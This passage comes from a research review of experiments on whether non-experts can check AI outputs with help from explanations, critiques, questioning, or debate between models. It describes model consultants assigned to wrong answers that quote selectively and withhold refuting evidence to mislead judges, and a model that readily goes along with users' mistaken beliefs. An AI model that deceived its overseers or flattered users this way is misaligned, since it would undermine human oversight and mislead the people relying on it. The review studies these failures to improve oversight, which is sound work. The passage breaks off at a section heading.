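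When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. Adding the passages did not significantly reduce this harm, even though participants spent long enough on each claim to read them. Showing people arguments for both verdicts did reduce it, but also removed much of the benefit of a correct explanation.

ChatGPT's explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. Readers were right on 74%, so they would have done better by always accepting the explanations. They rejected 35% of the wrong explanations and 13% of the right ones, a ratio of 2.7. When the model is right 78% of the time, that ratio has to exceed 3.5 for readers to do better than always accepting.

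When readers did reject a wrong explanation, they had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was then taken to New York for burial. ChatGPT called this false, but then explained that Hughes died in Massachusetts and is buried in the Bronx. Readers can catch a contradiction like this without outside knowledge, but a false explanation that is consistent lacks this clue.

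An earlier and larger study shows that explanations can fail to improve accuracy even when people working with an AI do better than either alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people and chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's verdict and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation, in the form of highlighted words from the review, were right 88% of the time.

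The results were similar for the logic questions, where the researchers themselves wrote a short argument for whichever answer the AI had picked. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations raised accuracy by five percentage points when the AI was wrong. Most people could already judge those reviews correctly on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing a few obvious mistakes.

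### Evidence without a verdict

Later research has mostly found the same pattern. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 disinformation study by Schmitt and colleagues, in which written explanations made non-experts more accurate but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. In their own fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues looked for a form of help that would avoid this blind trust, and found one that worked for a while.

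Their assistant split a sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Because these steps were separate, the researchers could show some and hide others. They compared nine kinds of help with no help, using separate groups of about 72 people. The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was low. On these, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unaided people.

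Only the search results together with the selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, significantly raised accuracy. People given this help were right 73.3% of the time. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with two opposing fact-checks side by side, neither significantly different from accuracy with no help.

When the assistant was right, people who saw its reasoning and verdicts along with the quotations were right 86% of the time, compared with 71% for unaided people. When it was wrong, the published averages imply that they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided people. People who saw only the quotations were right 79% of the time when the assistant's hidden verdict was right and 64% when it was wrong, so they did better than unaided people in the first case and no worse in the second.

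Several common remedies failed to prevent over-reliance. Participants followed the assistant's wrong verdicts too often even though the researchers had warned them that it could be misleading. Some participants also saw its confidence score, which was low for all of these sentences, and still over-relied on it. A bonus for accuracy, worth as much as the hourly wage, did not reduce over-reliance.

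The success of bare evidence calls for some caution because it was one of nine comparisons and its p-value was 0.023. If no kind of help worked, nine independent comparisons would still produce at least one result that strong about a fifth of the time. The benefit also disappeared when Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who had by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the difficult sentences had risen to 74.1%. Quotations no longer improved on this, and the full display of reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered it to 70.0%.

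To beat the deference baseline, the team let the AI decide the sentences on which it was confident and had people decide the rest by majority vote. Over all 1,918 sentences, this raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3% with unaided people and 91.3% with people who saw the quotations. But the people who saw the quotations included raters from the earlier rounds. In the later round, when both groups had practice, accuracy was 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with people who saw the quotations. Most of the gain therefore came from having people decide the sentences on which the AI was unsure, and little of it clearly came from the help they received. The researchers also chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which may have inflated the results somewhat.

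### A list of questions to research

If verdicts mislead and evidence soon stops helping, an assistant could instead suggest what the rater should look into. Recchia and colleagues tested this in their main experiment with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who worked through 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban.

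For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was. They then read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right. Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4 and meant to help them check that answer. Everyone revised their estimates, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools, and gave final estimates.

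The list did not improve accuracy. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Given the spread of individual scores, a true benefit of more than one or two percentage points is unlikely. GPT-4's answers were right on 75% of the questions, so even after hours of research, neither group did better than if they had accepted every answer. The list seemed to lower accuracy in the first wave of participants, but not in the second.

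Part of the problem was the quality of the list. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and judged that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. Every list contained at least one useful suggestion, but participants could not tell which suggestions were useful, and some would have taken a long time to research properly.

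The web research helped people on average. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose more when it was right than when it was wrong, but it rose in both cases, with or without the list. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Many participants wrote that they had become more confident because they found no evidence against the AI's answer. One of them, who had used all the suggested questions, found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and wrongly concluded that it must be right.

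Becoming more confident after an unsuccessful search for errors is not a mistake in itself. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and that research exposes 40% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. A person who finds nothing wrong should then be

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.6} \approx 83\%$$

confident in the answer. But that person should lose all confidence in the wrong answers that the research does expose. Averaged over all the model's wrong answers, confidence should fall from 75% to 50%. In the experiment it rose. Participants seem to have overestimated how likely they were to find an error if there was one, although with only 12 wrong answers, a few unusually misleading questions could account for much of the effect.

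### Attention, anchoring and the flaws nobody mentions

Like Ana in the contract example, raters who receive a critique may work through its points without searching for flaws it leaves out. McAleese and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts added few comments and missed about as many serious problems as CriticGPT did. But the results would be the same if the contractors had kept looking and CriticGPT had already found everything they could find. A direct test would be to plant two flaws in an output, mention only one in the critique, and compare how often raters with and without the critique find the other, but none of these experiments did that.

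The omissions are unlikely to be random. The basic version of CriticGPT learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the bugs contractors had inserted for its training. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their model could sometimes recognise a poor summary without being able to describe the flaw. McAleese and colleagues, however, found many cases of the opposite. They trained separate models to detect whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still pointed out the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

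*Anchoring* is the influence of an initial judgment on later ones. A rater who reads "this summary is wrong" before reading the summary may judge it more harshly than one who reads the summary first. The experiments with explanations are consistent with anchoring but don't isolate it, because people may also defer to an assistant for good reasons. In Si and colleagues' study, participants were right 59% of the time without help and ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so it made sense for anyone who couldn't check ChatGPT's verdict to accept it. Deferring is harder to justify in Jain and colleagues' study, where people were more accurate than the assistant on the sentences in question.

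A small study of academic peer review illustrates how anchoring could arise. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), four people supervised a critique that ChatGPT-5.1 had written of one borderline paper. They noted where they agreed or disagreed with the critique and what it had left out, and then formed their own judgment. All four found this easier than ordinary reviewing. They did not have to read the paper, though two of them consulted it. A supervisor who works only from the critique has no independent view to compare it with, and can hardly notice what it omits. Wang and colleagues report no measurement of anchoring.

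Jain and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues suggesting that having raters commit to a verdict before they see any help can reduce over-reliance. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment recorded an estimate before reading GPT-4's answer, but still grew more confident in its wrong answers. Because all of them recorded an estimate first, the experiment can't show whether they would have deferred even more without that step.

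## Sandwiching experiments: non-experts who questioned a model

In an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2022, Bowman and colleagues let participants ask a model anything they liked, including about points that a fixed critique might leave out. The participants answered multiple-choice questions rather than rating a finished output, but they faced a rater's main difficulty of deciding which of a model's claims to believe on an unfamiliar subject.

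### People, the model, and people with the model

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for exams, from high-school to professional level, in subjects such as law and sociology. The questions in QuALITY are about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes per question.

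The screen showed the question beside a chat window. The model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic had trained to be helpful. For QuALITY, it received the full story at the start of the chat, but in both tasks it received the question only if the participant typed it in. Participants could press the reset button as often as they liked, and they rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale.

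The data-labelling company Surge AI supplied ten participants, five for each task. They answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it or any other outside source. The results below exclude one participant per task, for reasons explained later.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66% | 67% |
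| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

In the third row, the model reasoned through each question 20 times, and a program trained to predict raters' preferences picked the best attempt. People with the model still scored about ten percentage points higher than this on both tasks, and each person scored above 71%. The comparison is a little rough because the people answered samples of 100 questions, while the model answered the full sets. Chance alone could well make a sample that small a few points easier or harder than the rest.

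Conversations about MMLU questions averaged 10.9 turns and two resets. Conversations about QuALITY questions, which had a time limit, averaged 6.3 turns, and participants almost never reset them.

Access to the model made participants much more confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly more than their accuracy justified, which made their calibration worse. On QuALITY, where unaided participants had not been confident enough, it rose from 38% to 75%, which was about right and improved their calibration.

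The weighted vote combined the four participants' answers by multiplying the probabilities they gave. Of the answers it gave with the maximum confidence of 99%, 19% were wrong on MMLU and 12% on QuALITY. Multiplying probabilities makes sense if people make their mistakes independently, but these four had all consulted the same model. If the model gave them all the same false information, the vote counted one error as agreement among four people. The MMLU results fit this explanation, since voting raised accuracy by nine points for unaided people but only three for people with the model.

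#### Three limits of the design

Bowman and colleagues showed participants the right answer after each question so that they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Raters can't learn this way when their questions have no known answers. This feedback may have had only a small effect on accuracy, since participants improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of their work with the model.

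The researchers also dropped the best unaided participant from each task. One scored 84% on MMLU without help and the other scored 89% on QuALITY, both higher than the model's best result. Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, so there was a reason to exclude them. With them included, unaided accuracy would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. Excluding them also made it harder to observe cases in which the model doesn't help.

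The main limitation for comparing questioning with critique is that no participants received a fixed critique. Participants who could talk to a model scored 18 points higher on MMLU and 28 points higher on QuALITY than unaided people. They might have gained more, less or the same amount from only reading the model's answer and reasoning.

### How participants questioned the model

The transcripts and the participants' notes show several ways of questioning the model. Bowman and colleagues did not test them separately, so it's unclear which raised accuracy.

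#### Facts before verdicts

Participants found it useful to ask about individual facts and terms before asking for the answer. One MMLU question described a deed that limited future buyers of some farmland to single-family houses on lots of at least two acres. The choices for classifying this restriction were an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment and a negative covenant.

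The participant first described the deed without giving the options, and the model called the rule a "restrictive covenant", which was not on the list. After resetting the chat, the participant asked for definitions of the three kinds of covenant, one at a time, then asked which would cover a limit on lot size and type of dwelling. The model picked the negative covenant. The participant also asked what an easement was, reset the chat again, and entered the question with all four options. The model again chose the negative covenant, which was correct.

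The participant had the definitions before asking for a final verdict, so they could judge for themselves whether the verdict fitted. One participant wrote that asking for facts first helped them avoid "get[ting] primed" by false answers. A critique that begins with its conclusion raises the same worry about anchoring.

#### Each option as true or false

Another method was to turn each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation after each one. The instructions recommended resets because the model tended not to contradict its earlier answers. If the model called two incompatible options true, or all four options false, the participant knew that at least one answer was wrong. One participant also thought that the narrow format made the model less likely to invent supporting details.

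The method can fail when the model makes the same mistake every time. One question was which leadership style got the most work out of the subjects in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and colleagues. The right answer was authoritarian. When a participant asked whether it was laissez-faire, the model answered that it was not and that the democratic group had been the most productive. After a reset, the participant asked about authoritarian leadership. The model again answered no, and its answer favored leaders who involve their followers. The participant wrongly chose "democratic".

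The model's two replies contradicted each other. In the first, laissez-faire leadership had produced the least work and authoritarian leadership a moderate amount, while in the second, authoritarian leadership was the least effective. But both replies favoured the same kind of leader, so the participant could easily take both as confirmation. The participant also never asked directly about the democratic option.

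#### Requests for quotations

With QuALITY, participants could check the model against the story by asking it for a passage containing the answer and then searching the text for that passage. Even when the model paraphrased, its reply often contained a distinctive word, such as "Jupiter", that they could search for. Participants found the model more reliable on facts than on interpretation. When asked about a story's message, it tended to invent things or build on weak hints in the text.

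The quotations were not always relevant. In one transcript, the participant asked what the hero of a story had lost by spending a night in a pleasure palace, and asked for the supporting passage. The model replied that he had let a space pirate escape, but it quoted a passage about a love letter and a dancer that doesn't mention the pirate. The participant kept asking and eventually chose the right option.

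#### Corrections the model accepted too easily

Participants working on MMLU questions also noticed that the model readily accepted corrections. This helped when they had spotted a real mistake, because the model could continue from the corrected point. But the model also went along with participants' misunderstandings. A long conversation could therefore accumulate the participant's errors as well as the model's own, which it was slow to retract unprompted. A reset clears both from the model's input, but a participant who still holds a mistaken belief can reintroduce it in the next question.

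One of the tips for QuALITY carried the same risk. Participants suggested including confirmed facts in a question, such as asking why a character was *not* at the party once they had established that he wasn't there. If they are wrong about the fact, a model that readily goes along with the user may give a reason anyway.

Some of these methods need no dialogue. A developer could ask the model the true-or-false questions and request the quotations in advance, then give every rater the results in writing. Definitions are harder to prepare, because which ones a rater needs depends on what they already know.

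### Whether the questioning produced the gain

Bowman and colleagues saw evidence that participants' prompts drew better reasoning out of the model than the researchers' standard prompts did. That would make the participants good at using the model, a valuable skill but a different one from catching its errors. The advantage also shrinks as models learn to reason at length without being told to.

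Recchia and colleagues proposed a less flattering explanation after obtaining the transcripts. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent none, and participants who reset the chat at least once were less likely to be right. Bowman's team had repeated the experiment with a stronger model, and the gap was wider in that data, with 3.6 messages before a right answer and 5.8 before a wrong one. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference in either data set.

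Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the MMLU questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. People who follow this rule can beat the deference baseline without checking any of the model's answers.

A rough calculation, which appears in neither paper, shows how far the rule could go. Suppose unaided people know the answer to a share $k$ of the MMLU questions and guess among four options on the rest. Their score of 57% then implies

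$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.57, \qquad k \approx 0.43.$$

If they answer those 43% themselves and accept the model's direct answer on the remaining 57%, they score

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.57 \approx 0.75,$$

which is exactly what people with the model achieved. The estimate is somewhat generous. It assumes that people can tell when they know an answer, and that the model does as well on questions they don't know as on the others, when in fact the same questions are probably hard for both. Still, the rule could account for most of the gain on MMLU, and perhaps all of it.

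Recchia and colleagues argue that the rule would not have helped on QuALITY because participants had no time to read the stories. This may be slightly overstated. Unaided participants scored 49% in five minutes, compared with 25% for guessing, so they must have learned something by skimming. But participants with the model had to split their five minutes between skimming and asking questions. QuALITY is therefore the better evidence that conversation itself helped, probably by pointing people to the right part of the text.

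#### Long conversations and hard questions

People ask the model more about the test questions they find hard, and they get more of those wrong whatever they do. The MMLU transcripts are therefore not evidence that asking the model more questions makes people less accurate.

An invented example shows how this pattern can mislead. Half of the questions are easy for a participant, who sends three messages about each and gets 90% right. The other half are hard. The participant would get 45% of these right without asking, and gets 60% right after sending six messages about each. Questioning clearly helps, yet the participant sends an average of 4.2 messages before a right answer and 5.4 before a wrong one, about the same gap as in the real data.

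The statistical tests also treat the 399 MMLU answers as independent, although they came from four people answering the same 100 questions. This probably makes the results look more certain than they are, but the repeat with a stronger model gives them some support.

Researchers could use the shared questions to compare long and short conversations about the same question, which would remove differences in difficulty between questions. Recchia and colleagues don't report one. Such a comparison would still leave differences in what each person knew, so a firm answer requires an experiment that controls how much people may ask.

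The reanalysis undermines the idea that long cross-examination produced the good results on MMLU, because people did best on the questions they didn't discuss at all.

### A test with less familiar questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran the chat experiment in which 192 people scored 71% and the model alone scored 75%. They chose questions on subjects that people would know little about. Each participant answered four questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban. The model had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and they could not consult anything else.

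(The researchers mention GPT-4 when they introduce this experiment in the longer version of their paper. In its methods section and appendix, and in the published version, they give the model as GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5 is almost certainly the model that people questioned.)

A tutorial taught participants the methods from the earlier experiment. They learned to ask for specific facts, to test each option as true or false after a reset, to request explanations, and to check single facts from a long explanation in a fresh chat. They spent about seven minutes on each question.

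Participants who had only the conversation to go on answered 69% of the questions correctly, significantly fewer than the 75% the model answered correctly. They would have scored higher by pressing the button that sent the model the original question and accepting its answer.

By the earlier calculation, people in this experiment could add little to the model's accuracy. If they score 55% unaided on two-option questions, they know the answer to about one in ten and guess the rest. They would score about 78% if they answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others. This is only slightly more than the model alone scored, and participants scored less than 78%.

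The two experiments also differed in length and feedback. Bowman and colleagues' participants worked through 100 questions and saw the right answer after each, while Recchia and colleagues' participants had four questions and no feedback. Practice may explain part of the difference in results. The second experiment showed no sign that short conversations went with right answers, which suggests that few participants used the simple rule, or that they used it badly.

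#### The 72 wrong answers that people overcame

Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) got it right. Given the overall accuracy of 71%, participants must have been right on about 82% of the questions the model got right, which means they rejected about 18% of its right answers. They were therefore about 2.1 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but they needed to be more than 3 times as likely to do better than they would have by always accepting the model's answer.

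The researchers read all 72 conversations to find out how people had done it:

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The participant drew out contradictions, pieced together information from several questions, or both | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer this time and didn't openly contradict itself later | 20 |
| The participant obtained no useful information | 6 |
| The participant seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
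| The participant consulted an outside source | 1 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |

The 40 conversations in the first row are the best evidence in either experiment that ordinary people can catch a model's errors by questioning it. They make up 21% of the cases in which the model was wrong. But in roughly 100 cases, people talked to the model and rejected a correct answer. Some of these errors may also have happened because the model changed its answer during the chat, as it did, to people's benefit, in 20 of the 72 cases.

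People did show some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence in the model's answer rose over the conversation by 1.5 in log-odds when the answer was right and by 0.8 when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues point out that questioners would find few contradictions in a model that has consistent but false beliefs, or in one that deceives competently. Lewin's leadership experiment is a small example of the first problem.

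#### A bonus for good questioning

Half of the participants knew that they could earn a £6 bonus, but the researchers found no significant effect on accuracy or on confidence in the right answer. Participants would earn the bonus if GPT-3.5's accuracy on 72 new questions rose by at least ten percentage points when the model imitated their way of questioning. A direct reward for right answers might have had a different effect.

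Nobody earned the bonus, but one participant came close. GPT-3.5 scored 84.9% with that person's conversations as a guide. This was the best of 192 attempts, so luck may have played a part. The conversations were particularly long, and the researchers think they worked by giving the model more steps in which to reconsider its first answer. If so, the model needed more time to reason, which a developer can provide without a rater.

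### Fixed arguments followed by questions

The other half of the participants first read two arguments written by GPT-3.5, one for each option. They could then use the chat like everyone else. The tutorial pointed out that at least one of the arguments had to contain a flaw and encouraged participants to start their questioning there.

This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had only the chat. The difference between the groups was not significant in the planned analysis, and 73% is not significantly different from the model's 75% either. In an analysis that Recchia and colleagues had not planned in advance, people who had read both arguments did clearly better than those who hadn't when the model's direct answer was wrong, with no comparable loss when it was right.

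Reading both sides also made people move less towards the model's answer than those who had only the chat. As a result, their stated probabilities were less accurate, measured by the average squared distance between each probability and the truth. This is unsurprising because the model was right three times out of four, so anyone who trusted it strongly would usually look well informed. If the model had been wrong more often, moving less towards its answer might have improved their probabilities.

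In Si and colleagues' study, by contrast, readers given fixed arguments for both verdicts lost much of the benefit when the model was right. In the chat experiment, people could ask questions afterwards about whichever argument seemed stronger, and this may have prevented that loss. But no group read the arguments without the chat, so the experiment can't show whether the conversation added anything. It does suggest that people who are going to question a model should first see a case against the model's answer.

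### Sandwiching newer models

MMLU no longer works for sandwiching. Its creators estimated expert accuracy at about 90%, and leading models have since reached that level, so experts no longer have a clear advantage when checking the results. Participants also need knowledge the model lacks to correct it, and on exam questions they now rarely have it. MMLU's questions have also been public since 2020, and Bowman and colleagues already noted that similar questions are common on the web, where models learn from them.

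QuALITY has the same problem to a lesser degree. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on QuALITY's harder questions. The model scored 80.6%, compared with 61.1% for a majority vote of unaided people. Across eight sets of questions on knowledge, long texts and deception, people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. The rule "answer what you know and otherwise defer" could therefore add at most 8.9 percentage points to the model's accuracy, even if people always knew when to overrule it. When Xu and colleagues chose between the human and model answers based on the confidence of each, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%.

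The margin is somewhat larger on tasks that researchers pick because both people and models get them wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deceptive or unsafe behaviour by an AI. Unaided people voting in groups of three were right on 12.7% of items where Anthropic's Sonnet was wrong.

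This margin shrank when a model helped the raters. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. The groups' accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In another, Google's Gemini divided the task into parts and suggested answers to those it was confident about, and accuracy on Sonnet's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed in both conditions, because people also got more items right where the model was right. Shi and colleagues caution that differences between the groups may have causes other than the help.

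This seems to conflict with the chat experiment, in which arguments for both options helped people when the model was wrong, but the two studies used different comparison groups. Recchia and colleagues compared people who had read both arguments with people who had only talked to the model, while Shi and colleagues compared people who saw several candidate answers with people who had no help. Seeing several answers may well lead to less deference than a plain conversation but more than working alone.

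*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), let people question several leading models freely, which neither of the other 2026 studies above did. The participants had little or no experience of biological experiments and worked on difficult biology problems, in some cases for many hours. On three of the four benchmarks with results for experts, they outperformed experts who had no such models. But the models alone often outperformed the people questioning them. The researchers take this to mean that participants weren't getting the best answers the models could give.

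People with a model did better than the model alone but worse than the experts in the 2022 sandwiching work, whereas here they did better than most of the expert groups but often worse than the model alone. When a model outperforms the experts as well, the experts can no longer serve as the final check, and researchers need questions whose answers they can establish another way.

In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) had the model question the non-expert instead. The task was to write the requirements for a website. The model broke it into small decisions and asked the user to choose between options or rank them. The user could also answer that they didn't know or didn't care. With GPT-5, the final document met 67% of the user's hidden wishes, compared with 50% after a free-form conversation and 48% with no conversation.

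With the other two models they tested, free conversation gave worse documents than no conversation, while the structured questions gave better ones. This is weak evidence about raters, because another language model played the user in most of the tests, and the user was describing what they wanted, not judging whether something was true. But it raises the possibility that having to think of the questions is part of what limits people in a free conversation.

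## Experiments that varied whether the judge could ask

Researchers can find out what asking questions adds by letting some people question an expert while others read a finished exchange on the same subject. Among experiments with human judges, the one by Khan and colleagues came closest to this design. It also limited how much each judge could ask, whereas Bowman and colleagues let participants decide.

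### Two kinds of debate and two kinds of consultancy

The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The questions came from the hard subset of QuALITY. The researchers kept only those that all readers with unlimited time, but fewer than half of those with 45 seconds, had answered correctly. Judges chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Those who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

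The experts were copies of GPT-4-Turbo that could read the whole story. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a copy that could not see the story picked the most persuasive one. The experts could quote from the story. Software checked every quotation and highlighted exact matches in green, so judges knew which quotations were genuine.

The debates had two opposing experts, and the consultancies had one expert, who was assigned a side at random. Both ran for three rounds. In the *interactive* versions, the judge could write a message before the second and third rounds. In the *static* versions, the judge read a finished transcript and then decided.

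| Condition | Who put questions to the experts | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody | 88% |
| Interactive debate | The human judge | 88% |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | 78%, both consultancies together |
| Interactive consultancy | The human judge | 78%, both consultancies together |

The experts' arguments could total at most 900 words in any condition, so a judge's question could change what the experts wrote about but not how much they could write.

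Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept the 21 whose verdicts agreed most with the others' and who explained their decisions well. Each judge received 47 questions, divided among the four conditions, and different judges saw the same question in different conditions. The judges answered the questions over four weeks without learning whether their answers were right. The researchers collected 953 judgments.

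Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever they were most unsure about. But with roughly 240 judgments in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of about six percentage points. Asking may therefore still have a small benefit, though a large one is unlikely.

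Judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of consultancy either. Debate's advantage over consultancy was much clearer in the static versions (p = 0.001) than in the interactive ones (p = 0.048). Since judges were equally accurate in both kinds of debate, they probably did somewhat better in consultancy when they asked their own questions, but this difference is too uncertain to rely on.

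### Who asks, and whether anyone asks

In the static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo played the judge and questioned the consultant between rounds, and the human then read the whole conversation. The two consultancies therefore differ in who asked the questions, and neither shows how accurately people would have judged with the consultant's arguments alone.

If a model's questions are about as useful as a person's, a developer could give raters a transcript of a model questioning the assistant. Raters would then not have to think up questions and wait for replies, which took 30 to 60 seconds a round in this experiment. But they couldn't ask about points that only they found unclear.

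Nobody asked questions in static debate, so comparing it with the debate in which the judge could ask shows what a judge's questions add. But both debates already contained a lot of criticism. The researchers instructed each debater to attack the opponent's argument in the second round and to answer the opponent's attack in the third. (Unlike debaters under OpenAI's cross-examination rule, these debaters could not question earlier copies of each other.) A judge's question may simply have raised something that the opponent was about to raise anyway.

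Static debate is the most similar of the four conditions to a plain fixed critique, because the judge reads a finished text that includes objections to both answers. It is not the same, because a rater with a critique usually has one assistant's list of flaws, with nobody to dispute it. The interactive conditions also allowed only limited questioning, since judges had two chances to write to the experts and could not restart the conversation.

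#### Why the questions missed the evidence

The researchers read the transcripts of all 161 wrong judgments and the judges' explanations for them. In 67% of the wrong verdicts on debates, the debater with the right answer had quoted the wrong passages. Often the debater never used a sentence in the story that would have settled the question. Only 5% of the wrong verdicts on debates involved that debater ignoring a concern the judge had raised. Debaters usually answered the judges' questions, but the answers seldom included the decisive passage, which was hard for the judges to ask for because they had not read the story.

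In consultancy, by contrast, 74% of the wrong verdicts were cases where the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that refuted it. If the judge asked for evidence on the other side, the consultant might give none. An honest consultant would have had none to give either, so the judge could not tell whether the consultant was hiding evidence or was right.

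This category covers both kinds of consultancy. In the static ones, GPT-4-Turbo had asked and failed, and the human could not try again. Much less often, in 14% of the wrong verdicts on consultancies, the judge agreed with a consultant who had offered no plausible evidence.

Accuracy varied widely between judges when the consultant was wrong and much less when it was right. Some people may be much better at noticing that a consultant is hiding something, but each judge saw only a few wrong consultants, so part of the variation is luck.

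### When a model is the judge

Khan and colleagues also used language models as judges, which let them test 400 questions. GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters, and several models then judged the transcripts. Each judge was less accurate after an interactive debate than after a static one.

Fleming's small replication, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, found a difference in the same direction. It used the same code, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role, but did not select the most persuasive arguments. The model judge was right on 33 of 40 questions after a static debate and on 30 after an interactive one. A difference of three questions could easily be chance, so this adds little to the larger test.

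The number of rounds also affected accuracy. In debates, model judges did best after one or two rounds, and a weak judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became much less accurate after that. In consultancies, accuracy rose as the conversation went on, up to the six rounds the researchers tried.

The judge came to believe both right and wrong consultants less often, but the drop was larger for wrong ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the model judge became less sycophantic towards the consultant as more questions appeared in the transcript. But each round also added another argument and more quotations, so the same changes might have occurred without any questions.

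These judges are several generations old. A current model would probably follow a long argument better than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, and might also ask better questions.

### Questioning a skilled human liar

GPT-4-Turbo's training had inclined it towards honesty, and it sometimes abandoned a wrong answer it had been told to defend. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by having people, mostly members of New York University's debating team, play the experts. The questions were again about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see, and the experts could reveal short passages that the judge knew to be genuine.

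Judges could write to the experts in every round of both debates and consultancies, so this experiment did not vary whether they could ask questions. It compared judges' accuracy with and without an opposing expert. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference may partly reflect who took part, because the team added consultancy partway through the project and the mix of participants changed over those months.

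Judges believed the wrong answer 40% of the time when a human consultant defended it. They reached about 25 wrong verdicts in the consultancies, and in 52% of these the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. This was by far the most common mistake, as it later was in Khan and colleagues' experiment. A few judges drew out the right passage through careful questioning.

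Consultants revealed an average of 5.8% of the story, while the two debaters together revealed 3.5%. Judges in consultancies still made more mistakes, because a dishonest consultant chose which passages they saw. In a debate, the opponent could quote a passage that the dishonest debater had left out, so the judge did not have to guess that it existed.

Judges sometimes ended debates too soon. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts on debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. Some judges also stopped immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could challenge their new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in such cases.

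#### Lies that were easier to catch than the truth was to confirm

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4 as the expert. Judges were right about equally often in the debates (78%) and the consultancies (80%). Oddly, judges in the consultancies were right more often when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

Michael and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 was bad at lying. A judge who caught it in a clumsy lie, or got it to make a good case for the other answer, had strong evidence that it was arguing for the wrong one. When GPT-4 was telling the truth, the judge got no such evidence and remained unsure.

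This is the most favorable result for questioning in these experiments, but it depended on a weakness that models were quickly losing. Months later, Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo consultants arguing for wrong answers misled judges often enough to lower consultancy's overall accuracy.

#### What another round was worth

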